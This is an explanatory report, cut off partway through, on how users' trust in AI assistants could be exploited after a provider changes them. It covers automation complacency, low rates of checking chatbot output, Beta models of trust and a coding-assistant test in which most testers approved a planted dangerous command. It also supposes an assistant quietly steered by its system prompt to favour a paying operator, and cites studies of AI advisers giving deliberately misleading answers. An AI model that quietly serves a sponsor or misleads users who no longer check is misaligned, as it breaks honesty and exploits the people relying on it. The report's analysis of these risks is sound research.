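# How accumulated user trust in AI assistants can be exploited after deployment

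## Trust, reliance and what a provider can change after release

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks when a person asks in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two widely used examples. Each runs on a large language model, a program first trained on a very large amount of text to continue a piece of writing, then trained further to give useful answers. The model runs on computers controlled by the company that offers the assistant (the provider). Users reach it over the internet and normally don't have a copy, so the provider can change it at any time without asking them to install or approve anything.

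Users' trust changes more slowly than a provider can change an assistant. People come to trust an assistant over weeks or months of good answers, and their trust is based on how it behaved during that time. If the provider later alters the assistant, users carry that trust over to a version that has not earned it. Exploitation here means using this trust to get users to accept advice, purchases or lower quality that they would have noticed and refused while they were still checking. The opportunity to do this is not evidence that any provider has done it.

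### What the terms mean

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people work with machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. For an AI assistant, this means a user's expectation that it will serve them well when they cannot fully check it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the assistant produced. People often have one without the other. Someone short of time may act on an answer they doubt, and someone who trusts the assistant may still do the job alone because it is quicker. According to a presentation on the website of the US National Academies, the correlation between trust and dependence is positive but often low, so a survey of how much people trust their assistants is a poor measure of how much they rely on them.

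Overreliance means relying on an assistant more than its abilities warrant. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) count both accepting a wrong output and delegating a decision the person should have kept as overreliance. They stress that people seldom do either on purpose.

Calibration is the match between how much a user trusts a system and how reliable it is. Lee and See add two properties that matter for a service that changes. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When it is poor, a large fall in capability produces only a small fall in trust. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows capability from moment to moment. When it is low, trust reflects only the long-run record. A user whose trust was well calibrated in March can therefore badly overtrust the system in April if it has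 become less reliable and their trust has stayed the same.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually after a long run of good performance. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation over other available evidence, including one's own correct judgment. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey treat the two as overlapping results of how people allocate attention, and report both in experts and beginners.

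A weekly train journey shows the difference between these terms. Every Friday a man asks his assistant which train will get him to his mother's house by seven. He trusts the assistant in that he expects a good answer, and he relies on it when he walks to the station for the 17:40 because the assistant named that train. In the first months he also checked the railway's own timetable. He has since stopped, which is complacency, because the assistant still gets about one Friday in thirty wrong and a missed connection can lose him the evening. One week he waits on the platform for the 17:40 because the assistant lists it as running, even though the departure board shows it as cancelled. This is automation bias, because he follows the assistant over better evidence in front of him. In both cases, he has overrelied on the assistant if it is wrong. His calibration is how closely his estimate of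 the assistant's error rate matches the real rate of about one in thirty. If he thinks it never makes mistakes, he overtrusts it.

### What a provider can alter

The model is only one part of an assistant. A provider can change any of the layers below while the user does nothing.

| Layer | What it does | What the user can normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers that turn a question into an answer | Often the model's name, but not whether the weights behind the name have changed |
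| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message | Nothing, in an ordinary chat window |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model works through a problem before answering | A setting, on some products and plans |
| Routing | Which of several models answers a given message | Sometimes a label, sometimes an answer on request |
| Retrieval and tools | What the assistant searches and which other programs it can use | Links and some activity, but not the material it passed over |
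| Memory | Stored details about the user that shape later answers | A partial list |
| Commercial placements | Adverts and paid listings | The advert, but not any effect of payment on the answer itself |

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record changes to most of these between March and October 2026. On 12 June the company withdrew its GPT-5.2 models, and existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.5. OpenAI had announced the change beforehand, and users who checked would have seen the new model name. But the same name can cover different behaviour or different models. GPT-5.5 Instant became the default model for all ChatGPT users on 5 May, and OpenAI changed how it answered on 28 May and again on 24 June without renaming it. Since October, "GPT-6" in the ordinary chat window has meant a model called Sol for most paying subscribers and one called Luna for people on the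 Free and Go plans.

Users may keep a provider's new default even when they can see and change the setting. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming assistant, from high to medium. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company explained the change in a message inside the product, then added startup notices and a selector when users complained, but most users stayed on medium. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-April people on the Pro versions of the Claude desktop app and of Cowork, another Anthropic product, could not change the default.

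OpenAI has changed how ChatGPT chooses between models several times. It introduced an automatic router with GPT-5 in 2025, then added manual modes (*ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, on the technology site The Decoder). That September it began testing a system that sends individual messages in sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model. The head of ChatGPT, quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2025), said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active when they asked, which means users have to think of asking. A year later OpenAI ended automatic switching to its slower reasoning models for Plus and Pro subscribers, but kept the ability to switch for safety purposes.

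With the remaining layers, users can see the output but have to guess what shaped it. OpenAI lets people inspect the saved memories and past chats behind a personalised reply, but warns that the list may not show every factor. In March 2026 it changed how ChatGPT retrieves product information from merchants, and shoppers could see the products that came up but not those that did not. It also extended advertising on the Free and Go plans to four more countries between April and June. Users can easily notice an advert that is separate from the answer, but they would not be able to tell from the screen if a payment had changed the answer itself.

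OpenAI published all of these changes in a release log, but users who have stopped checking the assistant's answers are unlikely to read it.

### The three conditions for exploitation

A provider can exploit users' accumulated trust in an AI assistant only if they seldom check its output and depend on a service the provider can change on its own.

Without trust, there is nothing to exploit, because a wary user is as wary of the altered assistant as of the old one. If users still check its answers, they will notice a change for the worse within the first few bad ones, at least on questions that checking can settle. And if the provider cannot change the service alone, the user's past experience stays valid because they are still using what they tested. This is true for someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights) and runs it on their own computer.

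Someone who uses an open-weight model through a company's servers is not protected from changes to it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 access points that ten companies offer to software developers, checking them hourly for more than four months. Companies typically sell developers access to a fixed version, so developers expect more stability than people in a chat window get. The study flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected open-weight models. Published weights protect users only if they control the machine running the model or can verify what the company is running.

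The first two conditions are hard to object to on their own. A very reliable assistant ought to be trusted, and a user who checked every answer would lose most of the time it saves. Any successful assistant will tend to produce both conditions, and the third comes with the usual way of delivering the product. All three are therefore common, and probably close to universal among heavy users of the big chat services. They make exploitation possible but don't determine whether it would be worthwhile.

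### Accident, economy and a change of objective

Suppose the assistant starts sending the man on slower trains. It may have got worse by accident, the provider may have decided to spend less on each answer, or the assistant may now partly serve someone else's interests.

Accidental quality degradation occurs when an assistant gets worse at its tasks without anyone deciding to make it worse and without any change in whom it serves. For example, on 26 March 2026 Anthropic made a change that was meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, so that resuming would be faster and cheaper. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude Code kept working with less and less record of why it had done what it did, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April and believes it also made customers'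 usage allowances drain faster.

Providers can deliberately cut costs by putting fewer resources into an answer. They can do this openly. From July 2026, ChatGPT users who exhausted their allowance of GPT-5.5 Instant were switched to GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, a fallback model not listed in the model menu. OpenAI announced the arrangement, which is most naturally read as rationing. Providers might also cut costs quietly, by serving a quantized model (one that stores its weights at lower numerical precision) or by switching to a lighter model at busy hours. Chauvin and colleagues list both as possibilities but did not find a company doing either.

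Anthropic's lower effort default is harder to classify. The change was deliberate, and less reasoning uses less computing, but the reasons Anthropic gave were long delays, which could make the program look frozen, and users' own usage limits. It later called the decision the wrong tradeoff and reversed it on 7 April. This is good evidence that Anthropic made a deliberate choice that lowered quality, but weak evidence that it wanted to save money.

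Objective drift is a change in what the assistant is in effect trying to achieve, after users have come to rely on it. In the train example, the provider might instruct the assistant in the system prompt to prefer an operator that pays commission. The assistant would be as capable as before but would use some of that capability to benefit the operator. Cost-cutting also benefits the provider, but the assistant still pursues the user's goal, with fewer resources.

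One edit to an assistant's hidden system prompt can affect all its users at once. Chauvin and colleagues mention three occasions in 2025 when a modified system prompt went out to users of Grok, xAI's assistant, on the social network X. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. Whether such an edit amounts to objective drift depends on its content. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to keep replies short, which made its programming work worse but did not change whose interests it served. An instruction to favour a sponsor would also go into the system prompt.

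Lee and See's account of trust helps explain why users struggle to tell these causes apart. People trust automation based on its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone built it). A bug or a cheaper model changes the process, which affects performance, while objective drift changes the purpose. The user of a chat assistant sees only part of its performance and has to infer everything else. The man on the slow train knows he arrived late, but not whether the assistant failed to look up the timetable, was given too little effort to compare the connections, or favoured the train's operator.

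Even the provider may not know for a while that its product has got worse. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026, but at first it found them hard to tell from the normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems. The effort default, the reasoning bug and the brevity instruction affected different shares of users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Fortune (2026) reported that by the time the company published its explanation, users were complaining that it had "gaslit" them, and one accused it of having pretended that nothing was wrong. Both the complaint and the company's account are understandable. For some weeks, customers can hardly tell whether a provider is unable to find a bug or is hiding a decision.

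The method Chauvin and colleagues used lets outsiders detect a shift in a model's outputs, but it cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, let alone a cost-saving motive from a commercial one. When the researchers asked four companies about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

Objective drift may also produce no visible decline. Users notice and complain when an assistant is forgetful, but a man whose assistant steers him from one adequate train to another because of a commission has little reason to complain. Drift is even harder to notice when there is no timetable to check. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people now defer to language models on life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgments, where there is no clear standard for a correct answer and overreliance is harder to detect.

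## How reliable automation reduces checking

Psychologists studied how people monitor mostly reliable machines long before chat assistants existed. They used simulated cockpits and control rooms, where a researcher can introduce a fault and count how many people miss it. These tasks are very different from asking a chatbot a question, but they let researchers separate the effects of the machine's past behavior and the person's other work on checking, which are hard to tell apart in daily life.

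### The flight-simulator experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss a machine's failures. Forty people each spent four half-hour sessions on a PC flight simulator. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's gauges for malfunctions. The software missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves. For one group, the software caught a constant share of malfunctions, low for some participants and high for others. For the other group, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the group with the constant share was catching substantially fewer of the malfunctions the software missed than the other group.

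*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with the same design, on 24 adults, in more detail. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The software caught 14 of them (87.5%) at high reliability and nine (56.25%) at low reliability, leaving two or seven for the participant to catch. When the software missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the only sign of trouble was a pointer that had drifted from the middle of its gauge. Participants pressed a key if they noticed. If they didn't, the malfunction cleared itself ten seconds after it began. After the fourth block, the group with changing reliability was detecting more than 80% of the malfunctions the software missed, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The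 constant-reliability group then improved but did not catch up with the other group.

The two groups met the same number of failures on average, so neither had more practice at catching them. They had also done equally well when they watched the gauges without software. Surprisingly, whether constant reliability was high or low made no significant difference. The researchers had started from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device early on and keep it if the device keeps behaving the same way. By that reasoning, software whose reliability kept changing would give people no chance to form a fixed view.

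Parasuraman and colleagues found that people missed failures when other work competed for their attention. When people only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or changing. A fixed view therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Failures came every few minutes in these experiments, but a user of a good assistant may get hundreds of sound answers before a bad one. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to that situation in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), in which the automation failed only once. People were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session or if they had a more complex set of tasks.

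In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute such results to divided attention. When someone has several tasks, the one a machine seems to be handling is the easiest to neglect. If nothing goes wrong, neglecting it starts to seem safe, and the person checks even less. This can happen without anyone deciding to stop checking. The explanation fits AI assistants fairly well, since people usually use them because they have other things to do.

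In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), participants supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule while an automated aid diagnosed its faults. To verify most diagnoses, they had to click open two to four readings, so the researchers could see whether they checked. In earlier studies with a similar task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of these had not opened all the readings they needed. The tendency was stronger among people who had never seen the aid fail in training.

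Some people still followed the aid after opening the reading that contradicted it. Manzey and colleagues suggest that they either discounted the reading or looked at it without taking it in. In a first experiment with 56 engineering students, these problems appeared whether the aid only named the fault or also carried out the repair. This gives some reason to expect the same problems with assistants that give advice and with those that act on their own.

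### When not checking is the right choice

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this line of research in *Attention and complacency* (2000). An operator with many instruments should only rarely check one that rarely goes wrong, and even an operator who checks as often as they should will miss failures that happen between checks. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher must work out how often the operator should check and show that they check less often than that.

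The objection is a serious one for the simulator studies, because it is hard to say how often participants should have checked the software. In the 1992 experiment, the researchers told them to supervise it but to focus on the other two tasks, and missing a fault had no visible consequence. Still, participants whose software missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes should have checked more often than those whose software missed two. If people had been adjusting their checking sensibly, those with the worse software should have caught a larger share of its failures, and they did not. This counts against the objection, but not decisively, because a modest difference could have gone undetected with only 24 participants.

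For an AI assistant, the right amount of checking depends on what a check is worth:

**value of a check = error rate × loss from an error × chance that the check catches the error**

Suppose a wrong answer would cost a user $50 and a check catches 80% of errors. After a long run of good answers, the user believes the assistant is wrong 0.2% of the time. A check is then worth 0.002 × $50 × 0.8, or $0.08. If it takes one minute and the user values their time at $20 an hour, it costs about $0.33. The user is right to skip it, because checking would waste about $0.25 per answer.

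If the provider then changes something and the error rate rises to 5%, the same check is worth 0.05 × $50 × 0.8, or $2.00, which is six times what it costs. Checking is worth its cost once the error rate passes about 0.8%, so the user should have resumed well before the rate reached 5%. But the user still believes the rate is 0.2% and so doesn't check. Each unchecked answer now costs $2.50 on average, compared with $0.83 for a checked one, which includes the minute spent checking and the errors the check misses.

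Users would learn of the new error rate mainly by checking, so someone who has stopped checking may not notice it. At a 5% error rate and an 80% catch rate, one check in 25 turns up an error on average. Someone who checks every answer finds out within a few dozen answers. Someone who checks one answer in 20 will go through about 500 answers on average before finding the first error, which takes nearly a year at ten questions a week. Ten spot checks in a row will all come back clean about two times in three, and the user could easily conclude that nothing has changed.

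So the formula leaves out part of the value of a check. Besides catching a current error, a check helps the user find out whether their earlier estimate of reliability still holds. With enough experience of a machine that never changes, this second benefit shrinks to almost nothing, and Moray and Inagaki's argument can justify very little checking. The benefit never disappears for a service that its provider can alter overnight. Its value then depends on how often the provider makes the service materially worse, which users have no good way of knowing.

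Users discover some errors without checking, because they act on the advice and soon learn whether it was right. Researchers call this ground-truth feedback. The man who asks his assistant about trains finds out that the 17:40 is cancelled when he gets to the platform, but if he reaches his mother's house at 18:50, he doesn't learn that another train would have got him there at 18:20. The simulator participants were in a similar position when a fault they had missed cleared itself.

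The chance of catching an error also depends on the kind of error. A user who checks the railway's timetable will usually notice if the assistant has suggested a train that doesn't run, but will seldom be able to tell that a commission tipped the choice between two trains that do. If a check caught only 5% of such cases, it would be worth about 12 cents even at a 5% error rate and a $50 loss, and a sensible user who knew the true error rate would still skip it. Low checking is partly a mistake that better information would correct and partly a reasonable response to checks that don't work.

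### Checking in coding assistants

Coding assistants provide the most detailed records of user behavior, because the software logs each request for permission and the user's response. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users of Claude Code by how many sessions they had completed. By default then, the program asked for approval before each action, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40%.

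Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced people (a turn is one stretch of Claude's work between the user's messages). Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, in which beginners approve each step, while experienced users let the program run and step in when something goes wrong. This reading is plausible and makes the auto-approval figure look much less like simple complacency.

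But people interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Claude sorted by cause, the largest group (32%) were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user had enough help to continue alone. Beginners who approve every step also have less need to interrupt, so the rate could rise as they gain experience and stop doing so, even if they don't become more watchful.

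Usage data of this kind can show how behaviour differs between new and experienced users on a large scale, but it is much weaker evidence of why. People who dislike handing over control may give up long before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting ones in the data. The figures also don't include how many errors each group missed, so we can't tell whether experienced users check too little. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the program was making fewer mistakes, intervening less may have been the right response.

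Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a more direct test of whether people catch errors. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

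That is a very low catch rate, and the decline fits the attention account, but the evidence has weaknesses. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no project of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline compares different people at different points instead of tracking the same people as they tire. Those who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been fast clickers from the start. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most human approvals with an automatic check.

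Anthropic found that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The high approval rate alone is little evidence of carelessness, because most requests concern routine commands and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Together, the two rates suggest that people save their scrutiny for decisions that seem worth the effort.

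Users who do check can still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes defective code that passed the available tests. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. Every participant worked under all three conditions, so differences between people don't explain the pattern.

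The experiment did not follow anyone over months of use. Dissanayake and colleagues' only evidence on longer use comes from interviews with 12 regular users of AI tools. One described examining the system's work at first, then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started verifying things again after an assistant cited an article that did not exist. These recollections show that people recognise the pattern in themselves, but not how common it is. Several interviewees realised only after something went wrong that they had stopped evaluating the system's work.

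### Doctors given faulty advice

The clearest causal evidence on professionals comes from a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o). For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT.

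Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors given the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The score covers all six cases, so if the harm was confined to the three altered cases, the gap on those was about 28 points.

The trial assigned the flawed advice at random, so the advice almost certainly caused the gap. But no group worked without ChatGPT, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. The trial also measured diagnoses rather than checking, and it did not test whether a long run of good answers had made these doctors less careful. It is evidence of automation bias, in which trained people follow a model's mistakes, but not evidence that the doctors had become complacent.

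*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy among very experienced readers fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of those suggestions from a general readiness to follow advice.

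### Everyday questions

Users can often check a chatbot's answer easily by looking a fact up, generating the answer again or asking for an explanation, whereas in many decision-support settings independent verification is practically impossible in the time available. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) makes this comparison and notes that none of the earlier work it discusses had directly tested whether trust reduces checking in open-ended chat. Findings from cockpits may not apply to chatbots, since a user could trust an assistant and still look things up out of habit.

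*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which participants rarely opened the sources that chatbots cited. ChatGPT's users were the most active, but even they hovered over only about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Participants were still highly satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate. The study measured behavior at one point in time, so it shows that checking is low but not that it has fallen. Some participants who didn't click may also have already known the answer.

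*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) followed people over three rounds of questions about videos. By the end, 15% more of them went straight to the AI without watching the relevant part of short videos, and 17% more did so for long ones. A minority did respond to bad answers. For short videos, 7.9% of people asked the AI and then checked the footage when the AI was helpful, compared with 15.7% when it was deceptive. Three rounds are enough to show a trend, but growing trust may not be the only cause, because people also take more shortcuts as they learn a tool or get bored with a task.

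Few studies last for months, and those that do tend not to measure checking itself. For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months, with 21 to 36 people each time. The share using AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Participants also solved mathematical problems and said whether they thought their answers were right and whether they could prove it. In the last survey, 47.8% got the hardest problem right, but the share who believed they had was 34.6 percentage points higher.

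Those results are worrying, but the study had no comparison group, and the group of participants changed between surveys. Hümmer and colleagues also asked people how confident they were that they could verify an answer, rather than recording whether they did. Someone who has become less confident might check more, or give up checking.

De Jong (2026) observes in the position paper *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session, and that the few longer ones concentrate on trust and reliance. In one of these, logistics professionals came to trust an AI planning system over time even though they recognised its imperfections. To find out whether users of current assistants become complacent in the strict sense, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, raise the assistant's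 error rate partway through without telling them, and count their checks before and after the change.

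## What happens to trust when reliability falls

A provider could not exploit users' trust for long if that trust fell as fast as the assistant's reliability. In early experiments, people lost trust after a failure they could see, but results differ on whether they regained it. In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray published a study in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days. They could control its pumps and heater by hand or leave them on automatic. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that the operators' trust rose slightly while a pump worked and dropped sharply when it failed on trials 26 and 40. Trust recovered gradually after a fault.

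Research on algorithm aversion found a more lasting reaction. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed people an algorithm's forecasts, including its mistakes. Many then chose a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had been more accurate. One explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so they see a single error as proof of a defect. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues point out that newer research contradicts the earlier evidence for this expectation. In other experiments, people trusted algorithms more than they should have, so aversion is far from universal.

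The two results are compatible. The plant operators kept working with the same pumps and saw them run properly again, whereas someone who drops a forecasting program stops seeing its forecasts and has no reason to change their mind. But people could see the errors in both studies, so neither covers what happens when an assistant gets worse and its users can't tell.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), measured the recovery of trust more closely. They gave 88 engineering students the space-capsule task that Manzey and colleagues also used. If a student acted on a wrong diagnosis from the automated aid, the alarm stayed red, so the error was easy to notice. One group saw the aid fail at the start of the session. Their trust fell sharply, rose slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses, and never reached the level of a group that had seen no failure.

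Seeing an early failure also made people more careful. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 20.4% of the students who had never seen it fail followed it, compared with 4.5% of those who had. But a longer run of correct diagnoses did not increase the risk. Among students who had seen no failure, 27.3% followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and 13.6% after 20. With only 22 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that each further success makes people more likely to miss the next failure.

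### Gradual changes in reliability

An assistant might get slightly worse every week, which is less obvious than a pump that stops working. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues studied gradual change over 300 trials. Participants judged which colour dominated an image, with a recommendation from an automated system. For one group, the system's accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, which is no better than chance. For the other group, it rose from 50% to 100%.

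Trust in the worsening system started high and fell as its recommendations got worse. Trust in the improving system also fell, and the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University, which ran the study, reports that it was still falling after the system became 100% reliable. The lab suggests that these participants decided early on that their own judgement was better and stopped paying attention to the recommendations. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, so they had no easy way to discover the improvement. In a second experiment, reliability rose from 70% to 100%, and trust rose with it.

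Trust fell in both groups, so some of the fall may have had nothing to do with reliability. Three hundred nearly identical trials are tedious, and people may have grown tired of the system. The first group's result is therefore not proof that people notice a decline in reliability. However, the rise in the 70% group suggests that tedium isn't the whole explanation.

Two follow-ups used almost the same task and got different results. In the first, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), 80 people answered before seeing the system's recommendation and then decided whether to change their answer. Their trust ratings stayed flat whether the system improved or got worse, but they tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it declined. The difference between these two trends was significant,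 though neither trend was significant alone. Participants may have judged each recommendation separately, rejecting more of them when more were visibly wrong, without lowering their opinion of the system.

Trust may not follow a system's reliability even when people get feedback. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) reports an experiment in which 80 people received the right answer after every trial. The group that began with a reliable system trusted it more throughout, even though its recommendations were wrong half the time by the end. Their accuracy fell along with the system's, which suggests that they kept following it.

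Participants' good first impression seems to have outlasted the performance that created it, even though they got immediate feedback. However, the study's design weakens this evidence. The images were 51% one colour and 49% the other, so participants could barely judge for themselves, and they rated their trust on the same slider 30 times. Someone who never moved the slider and always clicked "agree" would have produced the same flat trust and falling accuracy.

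### The Beta model of trust

A long record of success should slow the loss of trust even in a user who learns perfectly well from experience. The Beta model shows by how much. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent a person's trust at any moment by a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Their predicted trust is its average:

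**trust = a / (a + b)**

Each perceived success raises *a*, and each perceived failure raises *b*. Their starting values represent what the person expected before using the system. In the simplest version, *a* and *b* both start at 1 and every outcome adds 1 to one of them. Trust then starts at 0.5 and reaches 201/202, or about 0.995, after 200 straight successes.

Suppose reliability drops to 80% and the user asks 50 more questions. The assistant gets 40 right and 10 wrong. If the user notices every failure, *a* rises to 241 and *b* to 11, so trust is 241/252, or 0.956. If the user notices only two of the 10 failures and counts the other eight as correct answers, *a* is 249 and *b* is 3, so trust is 0.988. Even a user who notices every failure expects about four errors in 100 answers, but the assistant now makes about 20.

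People usually react more strongly to a failure than to a success, so in the model a perceived failure can add more than 1 to *b*. The table shows the same calculation with failures weighted more heavily.

| Amount each noticed failure adds to *b* | Trust if the user notices all 10 failures | Trust if the user notices 2 of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.988 |
| 2.5 | 0.903 | 0.976 |
| 5 | 0.825 | 0.958 |
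| 10 | 0.705 | 0.922 |

Weighting failures more heavily lowers trust much faster, but only when the user notices the failures. Someone who gives failures five times the weight but notices one in five ends up with a trust level of 0.958, almost the same as someone who weighs everything equally and notices every failure. However, if the attentive user with a weight of five stayed with the 80% assistant indefinitely, their trust would settle at about 0.44, far below the assistant's actual reliability. This is one way the model can produce algorithm aversion without assuming that people expect perfection.

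In this model, an assistant's most experienced users are the slowest to lose trust in it. With equal weights and every failure noticed, a user who had seen only 20 successes before the drop would be down to 0.847 after the same 50 questions, while a user who had seen 2,000 would still be at 0.995.

They are slow because the model gives an answer from last year the same weight as one from this morning, even if the provider has changed the assistant since. If users counted only the last 50 answers, trust would be 0.788 if they noticed every failure, which is about right, but still 0.942 if they noticed one failure in five. Ignoring older answers corrects for a change in the assistant, but not for errors the user doesn't see.

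Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while an imperfect detector looked for threats in the drones' images. The model's predictions of trust were typically off by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, better than two earlier models, and failures did lower most participants' trust more than successes raised it. The model fitted some people badly, including a few who reported almost no trust whatever happened and others whose trust swung up and down. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) reports a method that predicts a person's type of trust dynamics from their personal characteristics with 70% accuracy.

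The experiment lasted 100 trials, and Guo and Yang assumed that reliability stays constant and that people learn each outcome immediately. The calculations above therefore extend the model beyond what Guo and Yang tested. They show what follows if people keep a running tally, but not whether users of AI assistants do so.

Some recent evidence suggests that people don't adjust their trust steadily with each success or failure, as they would if they were keeping a tally. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, analysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who used AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the estimate did not change. If someone starts at 70% and gives that belief the weight of ten observations,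 one failure should lower their estimate to about 64%, a change large enough to register on a scale from 0 to 100.

Participants who never changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy may still have changed their beliefs, because they may have rounded or grown tired of adjusting the number. But the feedback they saw contradicted their estimates about as much as it contradicted other participants' estimates, and their final estimates were less accurate (off by 29.5 percentage points on average, compared with 21.1), so keeping the same number doesn't suggest that it was already correct.

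In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), people trusted AI answers less after detecting a run of misleading explanations than after detecting one. The study showed 205 people 40 AI answers with explanations, 10 of them correct and 30 wrong but plausibly explained, and asked how much they trusted each on a seven-point scale. After participants detected one misleading explanation, their trust in the next answer averaged 4.1. After ten detections in a row, it was close to 2. Runs of good explanations appeared to raise trust, from 4.2 to more than 5.8.

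These streaks are weaker evidence than they look. Fan and colleagues counted an explanation as detected if the participant had rated it 3 or lower, and someone who has just given ten low ratings will probably give another one whatever they have learned. The good streaks probably have the same problem, because a random order that includes 30 wrong answers would almost never contain ten correct ones in a row. In a cleaner comparison, trust in an answer did not depend significantly on whether the previous one had been misleading. Trust fell by only 0.005 points per answer, or about 0.2 points over the whole sequence.

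### Assistants with good and bad records

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on conversational AI. In four experiments, each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of those questions with an adviser that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

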